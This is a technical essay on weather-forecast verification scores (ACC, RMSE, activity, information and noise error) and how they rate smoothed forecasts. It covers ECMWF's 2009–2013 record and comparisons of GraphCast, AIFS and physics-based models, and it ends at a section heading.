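Murphy and Epstein attribute the loss to weather features that stay in the forecast after they have stopped being predictable. On day 10 the MRF model still produced deep lows over the oceans, as the real atmosphere does, but mostly in the wrong places. A smoother map would have had a smaller error but would not have resembled real weather.

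A user who wants small squared errors is again better off with the smoother map. For developers, ECMWF (2015) adds that a good weather model must have larger errors than climatology at some range, and that making a model more realistic can increase its errors. Tuning the model to reduce RMSE at day 10 could remove storms from it. ECMWF considers too much activity, by contrast, normally bad for every purpose.

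Some people doubt that users want damping. In 2024 ECMWF removed FuXi, a machine-learned model from Fudan University in Shanghai, from its public charts. Ben Bouallègue (2024), in *Accuracy versus activity*, explains that after day 5 FuXi gained a lot of accuracy but lost a lot of activity, and so resembled an ensemble mean, which ECMWF thought had limited value for users. The comparison measured accuracy by ACC, which does not change when all anomalies shrink uniformly, so such shrinking alone could not explain FuXi's gain. ECMWF's own machine-learned model, AIFS, also had a higher ACC than the physics-based control forecast, but its activity did not drift with lead time, which shows that better accuracy does not always require ever smoother maps.

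Much of the disagreement is about when to damp. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, point out that physics-based forecasts are calibrated in a separate step after the model has run, while machine-learned models are calibrated during training. Comparing their raw output therefore means comparing an uncalibrated forecast with a partly calibrated one. It seems better to keep small features in the model and damp the forecast afterwards, which anyone can do, because features that a model has smoothed away can't be restored.

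### ACC as a measure of potential

ACC was the first measure of potential skill discussed here, because linearly rescaling the anomalies does not change the score. Rank-based measures also ignore any other correction that keeps the forecast values in the same order.

A measure of potential can mislead a reader who takes it for a measure of performance. Murphy (1988) had already split several skill scores based on squared error into correlation, conditional bias and mean bias, using forecasts of rain probability and minimum temperature. The paper describes "fundamental deficiencies" in correlation as a measure of performance, because it ignores both kinds of bias. Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, extends the criticism to the squared correlation (the coefficient of determination). Neither coefficient alone is an adequate basis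 for firm conclusions about how good a forecast is or which of two forecasts is better.

That is right for forecasts as issued, but correlation limits how much skill a model can have. The MRF model's actual skill on day 5 was 0.47. A rival with an ACC below 0.68 could not have matched it on the same forecasts, whatever constant its developers multiplied the anomalies by, because its potential skill would have been below 0.47.

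Murphy and Epstein proposed interpreting the ACC by squaring it, but Bonavita and Geer note that this never became standard practice. Centres still publish the plain ACC, which makes forecasts at long lead times look better than they are. For example, an ACC of 0.30 on day 10 means that even with the best rescaling, the forecast's squared error would have been only 9% lower than climatology's.

Barnston (1992), in *Correspondence among the Correlation, RMSE, and Heidke Forecast Verification Measures*, took a more practical approach and related the scores to each other so that readers could compare studies that used different ones. If forecasts and observations are both standardized, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

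$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{2(1 - r)},$$

where r is the correlation. This is the identity from the previous section with g = 1 and no bias. It works fairly well for the MRF model in 1988, giving 0.62 on day 4 against Hirano's 0.60, and 1.18 on day 10 against 1.14. For the same day-10 forecast damped to its best amplitude, the conversion would still give 1.18, although the RMSE would be 0.95. It is safe only for models with close to full amplitude.

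How much of the potential a centre can realize depends on its past forecasts. *Verification of climate forecasts*, a set of lecture slides on seasonal prediction, describes mean bias as easy to remove with a history of earlier forecasts and conditional bias as sometimes removable. Correlation is the hardest to improve, but corrections that use the forecast's spatial pattern can raise it. Squared ACC is therefore the limit for correction by a single multiplying factor, and more flexible corrections can exceed it.

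### Information error and noise error

Bonavita and Geer returned to the question because machine-learned models and ensemble means had made smooth forecasts common. They argue that RMSE, ACC and other standard scores mix bias effects with forecast uncertainty. In the tropics, where errors grow slowly, an unimportant change in bias can outweigh everything else in the RMSE. They acknowledge that this criticism applies less to the centred ACC, which is unaffected by uniform bias and overall amplitude. But removing only the less predictable features, as ensemble averaging does, can raise the ACC too.

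Their alternative divides the forecast anomalies into a part that follows the pattern of the analysis anomalies and a remainder unrelated to it. The size of the matching part, which they call information, is $g\,\mathrm{ACC}$ in units of $A_a$. What it lacks is the information error, and the unrelated remainder is the noise error:

$$\mathrm{IE} = |1 - g\,\mathrm{ACC}|\,A_a, \qquad \mathrm{NE} = g\sqrt{1 - \mathrm{ACC}^2}\,A_a, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE}^2 = \mathrm{IE}^2 + \mathrm{NE}^2 .$$

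In routine use, Bonavita and Geer subtract the means first, so the information error and noise error make up the standard deviation of the error instead of the RMSE. For the MRF forecast on day 10, again ignoring mean bias, the information error is 0.72 and the noise error is 0.88. Damping to the best amplitude cuts the noise error to 0.29 but raises the information error to 0.91. Under their rule, a lower RMSE is an improvement only if the information error does not rise, so the reduction from damping would not count.

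Three experiments with ECMWF's physics-based model show how a developer might use the split. Reducing an unrealistically strong vertical mixing above the tropopause made winds more active and raised their RMSE in parts of the extratropics. The increase was entirely noise error, and most of the apparent damage was absent from the information error. In the southern stratosphere, a change to the time-stepping scheme lowered the RMSE and the activity but raised the information error. Adding data from a satellite microwave instrument reduced both errors and left activity largely unchanged, which is the clearest sign of a better forecast.

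The split also changed part of a comparison between GraphCast and ECMWF's model. When Bonavita and Geer used information error, GraphCast kept its lead of about 12 hours in Z500 outside the tropics, but ECMWF's model was as good or better for temperature at 2 m.

Bonavita and Geer go further and treat information error as a measure of resolution, the ability to tell different outcomes apart. By their own definition, post-processing cannot improve resolution. But multiplying the anomalies by a constant is post-processing, and it changes the information error, so their interpretation is hard to accept. In their ten-day Z500 forecasts for the northern hemisphere, the ensemble mean had an ACC above 0.7 and the control forecast had about 0.6. Yet they credit the control with more skill because its information was 626 m²/s², compared with 549 m²/s² for the ensemble mean. Multiplying the ensemble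 mean's anomalies by 1.14 would make the two information values equal. The ensemble mean would keep its higher ACC and still have less noise than the control.

Bonavita and Geer (2026), in *Separating the signal from the noise*, argue that nobody could exploit the score by making forecasts too active, because such forecasts would probably lose their skill. This may be true of a model run, but rescaling a finished forecast does not affect its correlation. They also find that the ensemble mean has the same information as its perturbed members, and present this as a consequence of the rule that post-processing cannot add resolution. Information is a linear function of the forecast anomalies, so the information in an average of forecasts always equals the average of their information, however much the averaging helps. The finding therefore shows less than it appears to. Information error is useful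 for detecting damping, but ACC remains the better measure of a forecast's potential after a linear correction.

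## ECMWF from 2009 to 2013, when correlation stood still and error fell

From the end of 2009 until early 2013, the 12-month average ACC of ECMWF's six-day HRES forecasts of Z500 in the northern extratropics stayed flat, while the RMSE of the same forecasts mostly kept falling, which indicated improvement. ECMWF introduced several new model versions in that time, and each had raised skill in tests before its release. Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the pause in progress was "probably erroneous" and that the main cause of the discrepancy was a change in the weather.

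The flat stretch came after a year of rapid gains. ECMWF released three model versions in 2009 and refined the HRES grid to 16 km in January 2010. The high scores that followed looked like a success for the forecasting system, and ECMWF's *Forecast performance 2011* noted that the day-6 northern ACC had stayed above 80% in every month of the year under review. Over the longer period from 2001, ACC rose by about 7.5 points per decade (a point is 0.01), with two stretches well above the trend, one from mid-2006 to mid-2007 and a larger one from mid-2009 to mid-2011. ACC may therefore have risen above its trend and then stayed level until the trend reached it. Thorpe and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet possible to distinguish this from a real plateau using the ACC curve alone.

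### How many metres make a point of ACC

When forecast and analysis have the same activity, A, the link between the scores is $\mathrm{ACC} = 1 - \mathrm{RMSE}^2/(2A^2)$. Over several years A changes, so ACC can move even if the errors stay the same size. Thorpe and colleagues differentiated the formula with respect to time:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{ACC}}{dt} = \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{A^3}\,\frac{dA}{dt} \;-\; \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}}{A^2}\,\frac{d\,\mathrm{RMSE}}{dt}.$$

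HRES typically has an activity of 94 m and an RMSE of 53 m, which give an ACC of 0.84. At these values, the first coefficient is 2809/830,584 = 0.0034 per metre and the second is 53/8836 = 0.0060 per metre. An extra metre of activity therefore raises ACC by 0.34 points, and an extra metre of RMSE lowers it by 0.60 points. One point of ACC corresponds to about 2.9 m of activity or 1.7 m of RMSE.

The same equation is easier to read in relative changes:

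$$\Delta\mathrm{ACC} \approx 2\,(1 - \mathrm{ACC})\left(\frac{\Delta A}{A} - \frac{\Delta\mathrm{RMSE}}{\mathrm{RMSE}}\right).$$

A 1% rise in activity has the same effect on ACC as a 1% fall in RMSE. Either change raises ACC by 0.8 points when ACC is 0.6, by about 0.3 points when it is 0.84, and by only 0.04 points when it is 0.98, which is typical of the first days of a forecast. Changes in the weather therefore affect ACC most at long lead times.

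### Four active months

The activity of the northern extratropics was unusually high from mid-2009 to mid-2011. December 2009 to February 2010 and December 2010 stand out in the monthly values, which Thorpe and colleagues describe but do not plot. The Arctic Oscillation (AO) was negative in all four months. The AO is a pattern of opposing changes in air pressure over the Arctic and the middle latitudes. In its negative phase, pressure is high over the Arctic and low further south. The negative phase in the winter of 2009–10 was extreme and persistent, and brought severe cold and snow to northern Europe and the United States.

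The smoothing stretched these four months into a two-year bump. A centred 12-month average covers about six months on either side of its date, so December 2009 affects the curve from mid-2009 and December 2010 affects it until mid-2011. For the same reason, the finer grid introduced in January 2010 already improved the averages for the second half of 2009.

| Period (12-month averages) | Activity | RMSE | ACC |
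|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2009 | rose rapidly | fell | rose sharply |
| Around mid-2011 | fell rapidly | fell rapidly | fell slightly |
| Mid-2011 to end of 2012 | changed little | changed little | changed little |

In 2009 the two terms of the equation moved the ACC in the same direction, and in 2011 they nearly cancelled. Suppose the activity falls from 100 m to 94 m while the RMSE falls from 53 m to 49.8 m. Both have dropped by 6%, so the ACC stays at 0.86. A reader who watches only the ACC would miss the 3 m reduction in error. By the sensitivities above, that reduction would have added nearly two points to the ACC if the activity had not changed.

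Part of the drop in RMSE in 2011 may also have come from the weather, because months with large anomalies often have large errors. But the weather was probably not the only cause, because from summer 2011 onwards monthly RMSE was noticeably lower than in the same months of earlier years.

### Better correlation and larger errors in the same weeks

*Recent Northern Hemisphere mid-latitude medium-range deterministic forecast skill* (Langland and Maue, 2012) covers the same winters with daily scores. It compares five-day Z500 forecasts from ECMWF, NCEP and the US Navy between October 2006 and September 2012, for latitudes from 20° to 80°N. In December 2009, in February 2010 and from late November 2010 to mid-January 2011, the ACC of the ECMWF and NCEP models was typically above 0.90. The AO was strongly negative in all these periods, and its index sometimes fell below −4 (four standard deviations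 below normal). ECMWF's ten-day forecasts reached a record ACC of between 0.7 and 0.8. Yet the five-day RMSE was larger than usual in December 2009, December 2010 and January 2011.

This is compatible with the falling RMSE that Thorpe and colleagues found for the second half of 2009. Their curve averages over 12 months and includes the benefit of the model upgrades in all seasons, whereas Langland and Maue compared weeks within a winter.

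Persistent anomalies raise ACC because a forecast gets much of the pattern right by keeping what was there at the start. Suppose a stationary pattern with a root mean square size of 34 m is added to both forecast and analysis, and is uncorrelated with their other anomalies. The activity rises from 94 m to 100 m, since 94² + 34² ≈ 100². The RMSE stays at 53 m because the added pattern cancels when one field is subtracted from the other, but the ACC rises from 0.84 to 0.86. The RMSE could then grow to 56 m before the ACC fell back to 0.84.

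The RMSE often grows when the anomalies are strong, because the same error in position then produces a larger error in metres, although it has no more effect on the ACC. A blocking high is a strong ridge that stays in place for days or weeks and diverts the westerly winds around it. Forecasts tend to misplace it only slightly, which helps the ACC, but its large amplitude can still make the RMSE high. Zonal flow, in which the winds blow almost directly from west to east, has weak ridges and troughs, so the errors are small in metres but can be a large share of the anomalies. In the following table, the first row gives typical values for HRES, and the other two give invented values.

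| Flow | Activity | RMSE | RMSE / activity | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 94 m | 53 m | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Blocked | 100 m | 55 m | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Zonal | 85 m | 50 m | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The blocked period has the best ACC and the worst RMSE, and the zonal period has the reverse. This happens whenever activity and error change in the same direction and activity changes by a larger percentage.

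Blocked weather can be hard to forecast. A model may correctly continue an existing block but miss when one begins or ends. Langland and Maue found that the worst forecasts, called dropouts, were most common when the Arctic Oscillation (AO) was changing phase or was positive.

Langland and Maue's finding is weaker for RMSE than for ACC. RMSE varied less with the AO, and they claim only "some evidence" that errors grew in the negative phase. One of their examples of small errors in the positive phase is April 2011, when spring would have reduced the errors anyway. They allow for the season when they explain why ACC did not rise that spring, and the same caution should apply to RMSE.

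### Was the atmosphere more predictable?

Thorpe and colleagues interpret the high ACC of 2009 to 2011 as a sign that the atmosphere was unusually predictable. Langland and Maue think the high ACC was at least partly an artefact of the size of the anomalies. They tested this with ECMWF's forecasts of the AO index. These were fairly accurate at five days and often badly wrong at ten, sometimes even in sign, but the size of their errors had no particular relation to the phase of the AO. If the model had simulated the negative phase better, its forecasts of the index should have been more accurate in that phase too.

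The two interpretations differ less than they seem to. An error of one unit is a quarter of the anomaly when the index is −4 and all of it when the index is −1, so a forecast with that error is much more informative than climatology in the first case and no better in the second. In this sense the atmosphere was more predictable, and the rise in ACC correctly reflected that. But the height forecasts were no more accurate in metres, and the rise was not due to any improvement in the model.

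The results for the positive phase of the AO are also hard to explain by the size of anomalies alone. A strongly positive AO is a large anomaly too, and earlier work cited by Langland and Maue had found high ACC in both phases of two related patterns. Langland and Maue found only a weak link between ACC and the positive phase of the AO, and sometimes a lower ACC. Besides the season, a likely reason is that a positive AO tends to go with more zonal flow. The AO index measures one pattern near the ground, so it is an imperfect substitute for the activity of Z500, which enters the formula.

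### Seasons, regions and models

The same conflict appears between seasons every year, and also between regions. In the middle latitudes, activity and RMSE are both highest in winter. Langland and Maue found that the ACC is also highest in winter, with abrupt changes in April and October. Summer forecasts are therefore better by RMSE and worse by ACC. Activity is only part of the reason. Winter errors grow mostly in large weather systems, which models handle well, while summer errors more often start in small-scale features such as thunderstorms.

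Comparing models on the same dates avoids most of this. The three centres' 30-day average ACCs rose and fell together in all seasons, although their models and their methods of combining observations differed. When either the ECMWF or the NCEP model scored above 0.90 on a forecast, the other very rarely scored below 0.80. ECMWF stayed ahead of the other two all year round. Weather that is easier for one model to forecast is mostly easier for the others too, so it has little effect on their order. RMSE and ACC should usually rank two models alike over the same winter, provided both models have realistic activity, but there is no reason to expect them to rank forecasts from two different winters alike.

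### A frozen model as the reference

A centre that wants to measure its own progress has to compare different years. Thorpe and colleagues recommend also tracking the scores of a second model that never changes, because any change in those scores must come from the weather or the observations. They used forecasts from the ERA-Interim system, which had a grid spacing of 80 km and kept a model version that had been operational from December 2006 to June 2007.

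From 2001, the ACC of ERA-Interim, which used a frozen model, rose by about 1.5 points per decade, probably because of better observations, compared with 7.5 for HRES. It also peaked in the same two periods as that of HRES, including a very high peak from mid-2009 to mid-2011, which no model upgrade could have caused. From mid-2011 to mid-2012, the ACC of ERA-Interim fell while that of HRES held steady, so HRES was still improving enough to offset less favourable weather. When Thorpe and colleagues scaled the HRES scores for each year from 2009 to 2012 by those of ERA-Interim, ACC and RMSE showed much the same progress at lead times from one to ten days.

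The scaling matters because subtracting one ACC from the other does not completely remove the effect of the weather. ERA-Interim had larger errors, with a typical RMSE of 62 m, which made its ACC more sensitive to activity. An extra 2.9 m of activity raised ERA-Interim's ACC by 1.3 points and HRES's by 1 point.

| Activity | HRES ACC (RMSE 53 m) | ERA-Interim ACC (RMSE 62 m) | Difference | Ratio of 1 − ACC |
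|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.052 | 0.73 |
| 94 m | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.059 | 0.73 |

HRES's lead grows by 0.7 points when the activity falls, although neither model has changed. Some of the widening gap that Thorpe and colleagues observed after mid-2011 would therefore have appeared without any upgrade. The ratio of the two models' 1 − ACC values is unaffected, because the activity cancels and leaves the squared ratio of their RMSEs. The problem is also smaller if the two models have similar errors, which supports Thorpe and colleagues' advice to keep the frozen system as close as possible to the operational one. They also wanted the frozen system to run in near-real time and to have at least a decade of past forecasts.

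### ECMWF's reports for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts from ERA5 have replaced those from ERA-Interim as the baseline. Haiden and colleagues use them for several scores, and the comparison sometimes changes how they interpret a record. The three-day position error of tropical cyclones reached its lowest value yet, just under 150 km, but relative to ERA5 it had been roughly constant for a few years, so they attribute the record partly to a more predictable season. The skill of rain forecasts started to decline in 2022, but so did that of ERA5, which suggested that the cause was the weather and not a fault in the newer model. The decline has since reversed, and the newer model's lead over ERA5 is close to its highest level.

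For RMSE, they also show the error of a persistence forecast, which assumes that the weather will stay as it is. In the southern hemisphere this error fell slightly, which probably helped the six-day forecast error reach its record low. In the northern hemisphere it rose but the forecast error still fell, which is better evidence of progress. The persistence error depends on more than activity. If ρ is the correlation between anomalies six days apart, the squared error of persistence is 2A²(1 − ρ), so a long-lasting block can raise the activity A and still make persistence more accurate by raising ρ.

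Evaluating an ensemble requires a probabilistic reference, but ERA5 supplies only a single forecast. ECMWF therefore "dresses" that forecast with a bell curve based on the mean and spread of its errors over the previous 30 days. It then compares the ensemble with this reference using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a probability forecast in the units of the outcome. By this measure, the ensemble's five-day skill reached its highest level after the model upgrade of November 2024. At ten days, year-to-year variation is still larger, so the reference does not filter out all the effects of the weather.

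*Forecast performance 2025*, a 2026 summary by Haiden and Chevallier, plots the ensemble's skill against the same dressed reference. It says the upgrade improved upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011. ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents its member states, also judged the upgrade "relative to the ERA5 benchmark". The primary headline score, which is based on the northern ACC, still has no such correction.

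ERA5 will eventually need a successor as the reference. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), the first ERA6 data should appear towards the end of 2027 and cover the years from 2007 onwards. If ERA6 forecasts are more accurate than ERA5 forecasts, they will be harder to beat. ECMWF would then have to recalculate the scores for earlier years against ERA6 forecasts so that the change of reference doesn't look like a loss of skill.

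## GraphCast against ECMWF's high-resolution model

In 2023 Google DeepMind published a comparison in *Science* between its machine-learned model GraphCast and ECMWF's physics-based HRES. In forecasts for 2018, GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time. It also had the higher ACC for Z500. But its developers had trained it to minimise squared error, so smoothing could explain part of its lead. When they smoothed both models' forecasts by the amount that minimised RMSE, GraphCast still had the lower RMSE on 88.0% of the combinations.

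### How the comparison worked

GraphCast is a neural network with 36.7 million parameters. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier, then repeats the step on its own output to forecast up to ten days ahead. The developers trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, and the final training stage minimised squared error over forecasts of up to three days.

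The *GraphCast* paper scores temperature, humidity, geopotential and two wind components at 13 pressure levels, plus four variables at or near the surface. These 69 fields, each scored at 20 lead times 12 hours apart, make up the 1,380 targets. As in WeatherBench 2, the paper compares each model with its own reference: ERA5 for GraphCast, and the starting states of later HRES forecasts for HRES.

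The team also had to make the starting states comparable. An analysis uses some observations made after its nominal time. HRES analyses use observations from up to three hours later. ERA5 analyses do the same at 06 and 18 UTC, but at 00 and 12 UTC they use observations from up to nine hours later. The team therefore started GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC. HRES runs from those times stop before day 4, so comparisons at longer lead times use HRES runs from 00 and 12 UTC. The team expected this switch to give HRES a slight advantage.

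GraphCast's RMSE for Z500 was about 7% to 14% lower than that of HRES. GraphCast was significantly better on 89.9% of all 1,380 targets. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, where errors had very little weight in training. Excluding the 50 hPa level raised the share to 96.9%, and excluding the 100 hPa level as well raised it to 99.7%. These percentages need some caution because errors at neighbouring levels and lead times are closely related, so the targets amount to far fewer than 1,380 independent tests, and all of them come from a single year.

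### How far ACC agrees

The paper's main figure shows both scores for Z500, and GraphCast leads on both at all lead times. The supplement plots both scores for the same 12 variables. But the full scorecard, the significance tests and the count of wins use only RMSE, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 1,380 rankings would change under ACC.

The link between RMSE and ACC shows where their agreement is most informative. Suppose HRES has full amplitude, both analyses have the same activity, and GraphCast's RMSE is 10% lower than that of HRES. The next table gives the ACC GraphCast would need to achieve that RMSE.

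| ACC of HRES | GraphCast's ACC if g = 1 | GraphCast's ACC if g = ACC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 0.90 | 0.919 | 0.915 |
| 0.80 | 0.838 | 0.822 |
| 0.60 | 0.676 | 0.593 |

In the first days, GraphCast can have a 10% lower RMSE than HRES only if its pattern is better, however smooth its forecast is. Once the ACC of HRES has fallen to 0.6, GraphCast could have the same lead with a slightly worse pattern if its forecast is smoother. Its higher ACC at long lead times therefore rules out the simplest explanation for its lead, that it only shrank all anomalies by the same factor.

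### The training-loss objection

GraphCast's training objective was almost the same as the score the team then used to evaluate it. Squared error rewards damped forecasts, and GraphCast learned to damp its forecasts, while HRES does not. Some of the gap in RMSE could therefore reflect GraphCast's training objective rather than greater skill at predicting the weather.

*The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023), an early ECMWF assessment of Huawei's machine-learned model Pangu-Weather, warns that RMSE discourages "bold forecasts" and recommends checking activity when comparing models.

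GraphCast's developers acknowledge that its forecasts are blurred. The forecasts have less variance than ERA5 at short and medium wavelengths, and the shortfall grows with lead time. The developers trained other versions on shorter forecasts, down to a single six-hour step. These versions tended to have lower errors at short lead times and higher errors at long ones, so the length of the training forecasts partly determines the lead times at which a model scores well.

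### Filtering both models

To test the objection, the team blurred the HRES forecasts too. They split each forecast into spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, and multiplied all waves of a given wavelength by the same weight. For each model, variable, level and lead time, they chose the weights that minimised squared error in forecasts for 2017, then applied them to the 2018 forecasts.

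If the waves at scale $\ell$ have amplitude ratio $g_\ell$ and correlation $\rho_\ell$ with the analysis, the best weight is

$$b_\ell = \frac{\rho_\ell}{g_\ell}.$$

If a model has a correlation of 0.4 at some scale, its waves at that scale get a weight of 0.4 when they have full amplitude. If the model has already damped them to 40% of their real amplitude, the weight is 1, which leaves them unchanged.

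HRES generally needed more blurring than GraphCast, as the objection implies. Filtering narrowed the gap between the models but rarely changed their order. GraphCast led on about 1,214 targets with filtering, compared with about 1,246 without it. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the filtered test pools squared errors over all dates before taking the root, whereas the main comparison takes the root for each date and then averages.

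This is good evidence that GraphCast's lead doesn't come only from damping the less predictable scales. The versions trained on shorter forecasts also had larger errors at long lead times than the full version, even after filtering, so training on longer forecasts did more than make the model blur its output.

However, the filters are less flexible than a neural network because they apply the same weights everywhere and on every date. A network can keep a sharp temperature contrast along a coast while smoothing an uncertain storm over the ocean. The team notes that the filters work less well for temperature at 2 m, which has many predictable small-scale details near coasts and mountains.

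The filters also act on whole fields, not on anomalies, which the team does not discuss as a limitation. Suppose that at one scale the climatology has four times the variance of the day's anomalies, and that the anomalies of a full-amplitude forecast have a correlation of 0.3 with the real ones. Multiplying only the anomalies by 0.3 would cut the squared error from 1.40 to 0.91, in units of the anomaly variance. But the filter also shrinks the climatology, so its best weight is (4 + 0.3)/(4 + 1) = 0.86, and the error falls only to 1.30. Damping can reduce HRES's error more than GraphCast's, so this restriction probably hurts HRES more, and the 88.0% may be somewhat too favourable to GraphCast.

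The filters also don't remove local biases. For most variables, GraphCast's biases were smaller on average than those of HRES up to day 6 and generally larger later, so correcting them separately could have widened or narrowed the gap between the models. The two models were also still verified against different analyses, and the team calls the differences between these analyses an important caveat. A rank-based measure such as potential CRPS (PC) allows a more flexible correction of each model's values.

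Filtering also leaves GraphCast without the small features it has lost, so a forecaster who needs realistic storms learns little from the 88.0%.

### Why ACC is only partial protection

ACC ignores uniform damping, but training on squared error damps each scale by a different amount. Let $p_\ell$ be the share of the analysis variance at scale $\ell$. Then

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum_\ell p_\ell\, g_\ell\, \rho_\ell}{\sqrt{\sum_\ell p_\ell\, g_\ell^2}}.$$

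For given correlations, the ACC is highest when $g_\ell$ is proportional to $\rho_\ell$, and the squared error is lowest when $g_\ell$ equals $\rho_\ell$. Ideal training on squared error therefore also gives the model the highest ACC it can get from scaling each wavelength.

In the following example, large features make up 80% of the variance and have a correlation of 0.7 with the analysis. Small features make up the other 20% and have a correlation of 0.2. The three forecasts differ only in the amplitudes of these features.

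| Forecast | Amplitude ratio, large features | Amplitude ratio, small features | Overall g | ACC | RMSE / $A_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amplitude | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Damped at each scale | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Damped, then scaled up | 1.11 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Damping lowers the RMSE by 13% and raises the ACC by 0.03 without adding information about the weather, so ACC limits the advantage of smoothing but doesn't remove it. A small lead on ACC at long range could come from smoothing alone. The filtering test is useful because it addresses this possibility.

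Overall activity can also fail to reveal smoothing. In the last row, the forecast is as active as the real atmosphere, although its small features have less than a third of their proper strength. In ECMWF's assessment, Pangu-Weather likewise had similar activity to the physics-based forecasts for both Z500 and temperature at 850 hPa, but its maps were clearly smoother at small scales.

Computing a separate correlation for each scale, a measure called spectral coherence, shows skill independently of smoothing. *Learning to Advect* uses this measure, and also finds that the amplitudes of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and its own model are close to the values that minimise squared error.

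### ECMWF's scorecards for AI models

ECMWF publishes activity alongside RMSE and ACC when it evaluates its machine-learned model, AIFS. In *AIFS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) compared an early version with ECMWF's physics-based model on forecasts for 2022. They verified both models against ECMWF's operational analysis and against observations from balloons and weather stations. AIFS scored better throughout the troposphere, often by about 10%. At longer lead times, its advantage in ACC for Z500 in the northern hemisphere was equivalent to more than 12 hours of forecast time. AIFS had somewhat lower activity than the physics-based model.

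The same evaluation also included a version of GraphCast that Google DeepMind had fine-tuned on ECMWF's analyses. In seven-day forecasts of Z500 for the northern extratropics, GraphCast had about the same activity as AIFS. Both smoothed more than the physics-based model but much less than the ensemble mean. In ACC, GraphCast was also much closer to AIFS than the physics-based model was. GraphCast therefore kept its lead when all the models started from the same centre's analyses, so its lead in the 2023 comparison is less likely to have come from the use of separate analyses.

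AIFS predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based model but made the storms too weak. Lang and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to smoothing and partly to training data in which cyclones are already too weak.

Developers partly choose how much a model smooths its forecasts. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe version 1.1, which improved on the pre-operational model's scores by about 4% to 6%. They designed the training to keep the smoothness about the same, so extra smoothing probably doesn't explain the gain. They could have raised the scores further by training more aggressively on long forecasts, but they chose a "subjective compromise" between RMSE and realism. In northern hemisphere forecasts for 2023, the new version's ACC advantage over the physics-based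 model was equivalent to 12 to 24 hours of lead time in the medium range.

Even so, version 1.1 had an obvious defect. It predicted too many partly cloudy skies, whereas observed skies are most often clear or completely overcast. Training on squared error typically causes this, because a forecast of half cover avoids the largest errors when either extreme is possible.

The extra activity of version 2 may not be the only reason for its slightly worse RMSE and ACC, because the comparison also used a different analysis for each version. When Chantry and colleagues started and verified both versions with the new analysis, the results were more favourable to version 2. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that version 2 also has a more realistic Hadley circulation, the large overturning of air in the tropics, but that the gains in realism did not lead directly to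 better scores.

Both models in the 2023 comparison are now dated. According to Haiden and Chevallier, the November 2024 upgrade alone improved the physics-based system's medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent. ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and other outside models when AIFS version 2 went live in May 2026, and planned version 3 for the fourth quarter of that year (ECMWF, 2026). Developers can also avoid much of the smoothing by training an ensemble on a probability score such as CRPS, which encourages realistic variability, according to ECMWF.

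### Southern Brazil in July 2024

A model can do well on global average and still do poorly in some regions. Rowell and Kupssinskü (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil*, compared GraphCast with HRES in four 10° by 10° areas, in four months from March 2024 to January 2025, and verified both models against ECMWF's operational analysis. In the southern area, GraphCast had the lower Z500 error in March, October and January at the five main lead times they list, but not in July.

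| Lead time | GraphCast's Z500 RMSE relative to HRES, South, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6% lower |
| 2 days | 30% higher |
| 5 days | 52% higher |
| 7 days | 7% higher |
| 10 days | 9% lower |

GraphCast's 52% deficit on day 5 was the worst result in the study. Smoothing is an unlikely cause, since moderate smoothing usually reduces RMSE. Smoothing may have helped GraphCast regain the lead after day 7, as Rowell and Kupssinskü suggest.

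They attribute the deficit to misplaced weather systems, which should lower ACC too. But they show ACC for this case only as curves, without giving values or saying which model did better. The relationship between the two scores suggests that they should rank the models the same way if both pool all dates. An RMSE 52% higher means a squared error 2.3 times as large. If HRES's anomalies were as large as those observed and its ACC were 0.95, GraphCast could match that ACC only if its anomalies were about 0.59 or 1.31 times as large as those observed. ECMWF's comparison found no departure that large in GraphCast's activity.

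However, the study pools the RMSE over forecasts but averages the ACC, so a few very bad forecasts could account for much of the RMSE gap. This seems to have happened in July. Between days 2 and 7, GraphCast's pooled RMSE rose above 300 m²/s² while HRES's stayed below 200. Yet on day 5, the RMSEs of individual forecasts differed by only 26 m²/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 110. The ACC gap could therefore be much smaller than the RMSE gap suggests, and the models could even rank differently by ACC.

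The average difference on day 5 was also not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Rowell and Kupssinskü prefer the pooled score because, they argue, using all grid points gives it more statistical power. But neighbouring points in one forecast share most of their error, so they add little independent evidence. The 52% is also the worst result from many combinations of month, area, variable and lead time, and covers a single winter month.

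Their preferred explanation is that GraphCast's six-hour steps are too long to follow fast-growing winter storms. But AIFS also advances in six-hour steps, and it outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model in the extratropics of both hemispheres over all of 2022. This makes step length a doubtful cause, although it doesn't rule out a problem specific to southern Brazil. Testing several more winters, with ACC values for each forecast, would show whether GraphCast has a persistent weakness there or had a few bad forecasts in one month.

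## The ensemble mean in WeatherBench 2

WeatherBench 2 includes the mean of ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, among its forecasts. In 2020 the mean had a lower RMSE than HRES at all but the shortest lead times, and averaging an ensemble normally raises the ACC too. Both scores therefore rank the mean above HRES, but neither shows that the mean is not a possible state of the weather. Its storms are too weak, and it lacks much of the small-scale detail of a real weather map.

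### One storm, two possible places

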